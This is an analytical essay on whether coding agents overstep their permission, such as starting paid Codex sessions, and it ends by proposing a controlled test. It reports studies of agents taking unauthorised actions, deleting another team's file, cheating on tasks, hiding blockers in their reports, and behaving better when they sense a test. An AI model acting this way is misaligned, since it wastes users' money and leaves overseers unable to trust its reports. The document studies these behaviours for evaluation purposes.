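A model that scores zero on a test may still fail at other times. If it has no failures in 50 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 6%, and even after 500 runs without a failure, the rate could be 0.6%. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building agents, reports that Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs in a separate set of simulated hacking challenges, compared with 60 of 499 for an earlier configuration.

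The system card also describes a test closer to ordinary work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 Codex tasks from inside the company, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging because the tasks weren't designed as traps. But the ratio doesn't show how often either model was flagged. The rate could have fallen from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%.

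OpenAI found that, in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, gain excessive access or get around controls. Of these, unauthorised transactions are the most similar to spending a user's allowance. If Anant's Codex ran Astra, his sessions were probably less likely to go beyond their task than they would have been in July. The finding doesn't show whether Claude would start those sessions.

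### Reports from one agent to another

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, too late for Anant's video. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

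Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic about the models' scores on the other alignment tests, which were mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

An omission matters more when the reader is another agent. Suppose a Codex session can't find the reference drawing of the fox, draws the fox from the written description and reports only that it has saved five frames. A person working with Codex directly might notice that the fox looked different, but Claude Code might read only the message, mark the batch as finished and later tell its user that every frame followed the reference. The final report would be false even though Claude Code had honestly passed on what it was told.

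Using many sessions makes it more likely that at least one will leave out an obstacle. If each session independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one omission in 161 sessions would be about 80%. At 5%, about eight sessions would be expected to leave one out. Both rates are invented. Claude Code can reduce the risk by requiring each session to list anything it couldn't find or had to replace.

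Cheating can also spread between agents through shared work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Of those who saw an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated.

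In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid's agents were teammates, whereas Claude Code was in charge of the Codex sessions. Sessions can copy each other's work only if they can see it, but later sessions can see earlier frames in a shared project folder. If one session fakes a frame, the safest response is probably to remove it from the folder before starting the next session.

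### Cheating and overreach

In December the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

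The figure of about one in 25 doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 would do what Anant described, because cheating is different from overreach. An agent cheats when it makes a task look finished without properly doing it. Claude Code would have cheated if it had copied stills from the original video and presented them as its own recreation, even without using anything it shouldn't. If it used Codex without permission to make 700 real frames, it overreached but did the work honestly.

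Cheating and overreach can overlap. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan also counts it as cheating when an agent crosses a boundary it shouldn't. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report, which most people would call overreach.

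The average also doesn't show which scenarios the failures happened in. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in all of them. For somebody in Anant's position, the first model might never cheat or always cheat, depending on the scenario.

User reports show the same distinction. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified complaints about agents. A language model labelled 1,566 of them as overeagerness and 217 as reward hacking, the usual technical name for this kind of cheating. Another 49 involve misuse of credentials, such as logins and keys. Users notice a deleted folder much more easily than a successful cheat, so agents don't necessarily overreach seven times as often as they cheat.

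A low cheating rate could still be a good sign. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small cheats are a warning about behaviour when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions some evidence for this, an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A model that cheated in half its runs would probably not be scrupulous about its user's accounts. But we can't work out from the 4.1% cheating rate how often a model would start Codex.

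Even cheating rates vary a lot between tests. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5's cheating rate was roughly 30%, compared with roughly 10% for Fable 5.2.

### Models that notice the test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would on somebody's computer. peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1, which Anant could have been using, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The task was also an obvious trap, so the high rates may not be typical.

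Anthropic looks for this awareness inside its models during the audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares how often models appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. By Anthropic's figures, this happened in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems fair, since Opus 5.5's good results could somewhat overstate how well it behaves, and these percentages don't show by how much.

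### A test that would answer the question

A direct test would give Claude Code the same 63-second video and request many times, changing only whether Codex was installed, whether the user mentioned it, and whether it was billed by flat subscription or by usage. Claude Code would need a way to see which billing applied. The mention should be neutral, such as "I use Codex at work", because the test is whether Claude Code uses Codex without permission.

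| | Codex absent | Codex installed, flat subscription | Codex installed, metered use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User doesn't mention Codex | Can Claude Code do the job alone? | Does it start using Codex by itself? | Does the cost make it ask or hold back? |
| User mentions Codex | Does it admit that Codex is missing? | Does the mention make it use Codex more or ask less? | Does it treat the mention as permission to spend? |

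The testers would record whether Claude Code used Codex, whether it asked first and whether it gave the approximate number of sessions in its final message. Asking after a single trial session could reasonably count as asking first. The testers should get the actual number from the OpenAI account's records, because an agent's own report of its work may be incomplete.

The test would also need a simulated user who can answer. If Claude Code asks for permission, this user could refuse in half the runs, to show whether Claude Code accepts a refusal. All the runs should use auto mode, because Manual mode would make Claude Code ask regardless of what the model chose to do.

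*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a useful model for part of such a test. It plants detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks, so a program can check whether an agent took one, and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. An installed copy of Codex could serve as a planted shortcut, although using it wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

About 80 runs in each of the six conditions would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 40%. At roughly $32 of OpenAI use per job, the 320 runs with Codex installed could cost about $10,000, plus the cost of Claude. A fake Codex that returned prepared pictures would be cheaper, but Claude might notice and behave differently. A shorter video would also save money, but it could remove what makes Anant's case interesting, because Claude Code might use six sessions without asking and still ask before using 161.

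If Claude Code used Codex in most of the runs where nobody had mentioned it, and rarely asked first, then the behaviour Anant described would be normal for that model. If it used Codex only after someone mentioned it, Anant's exact prompt would be the most important missing fact about his case.
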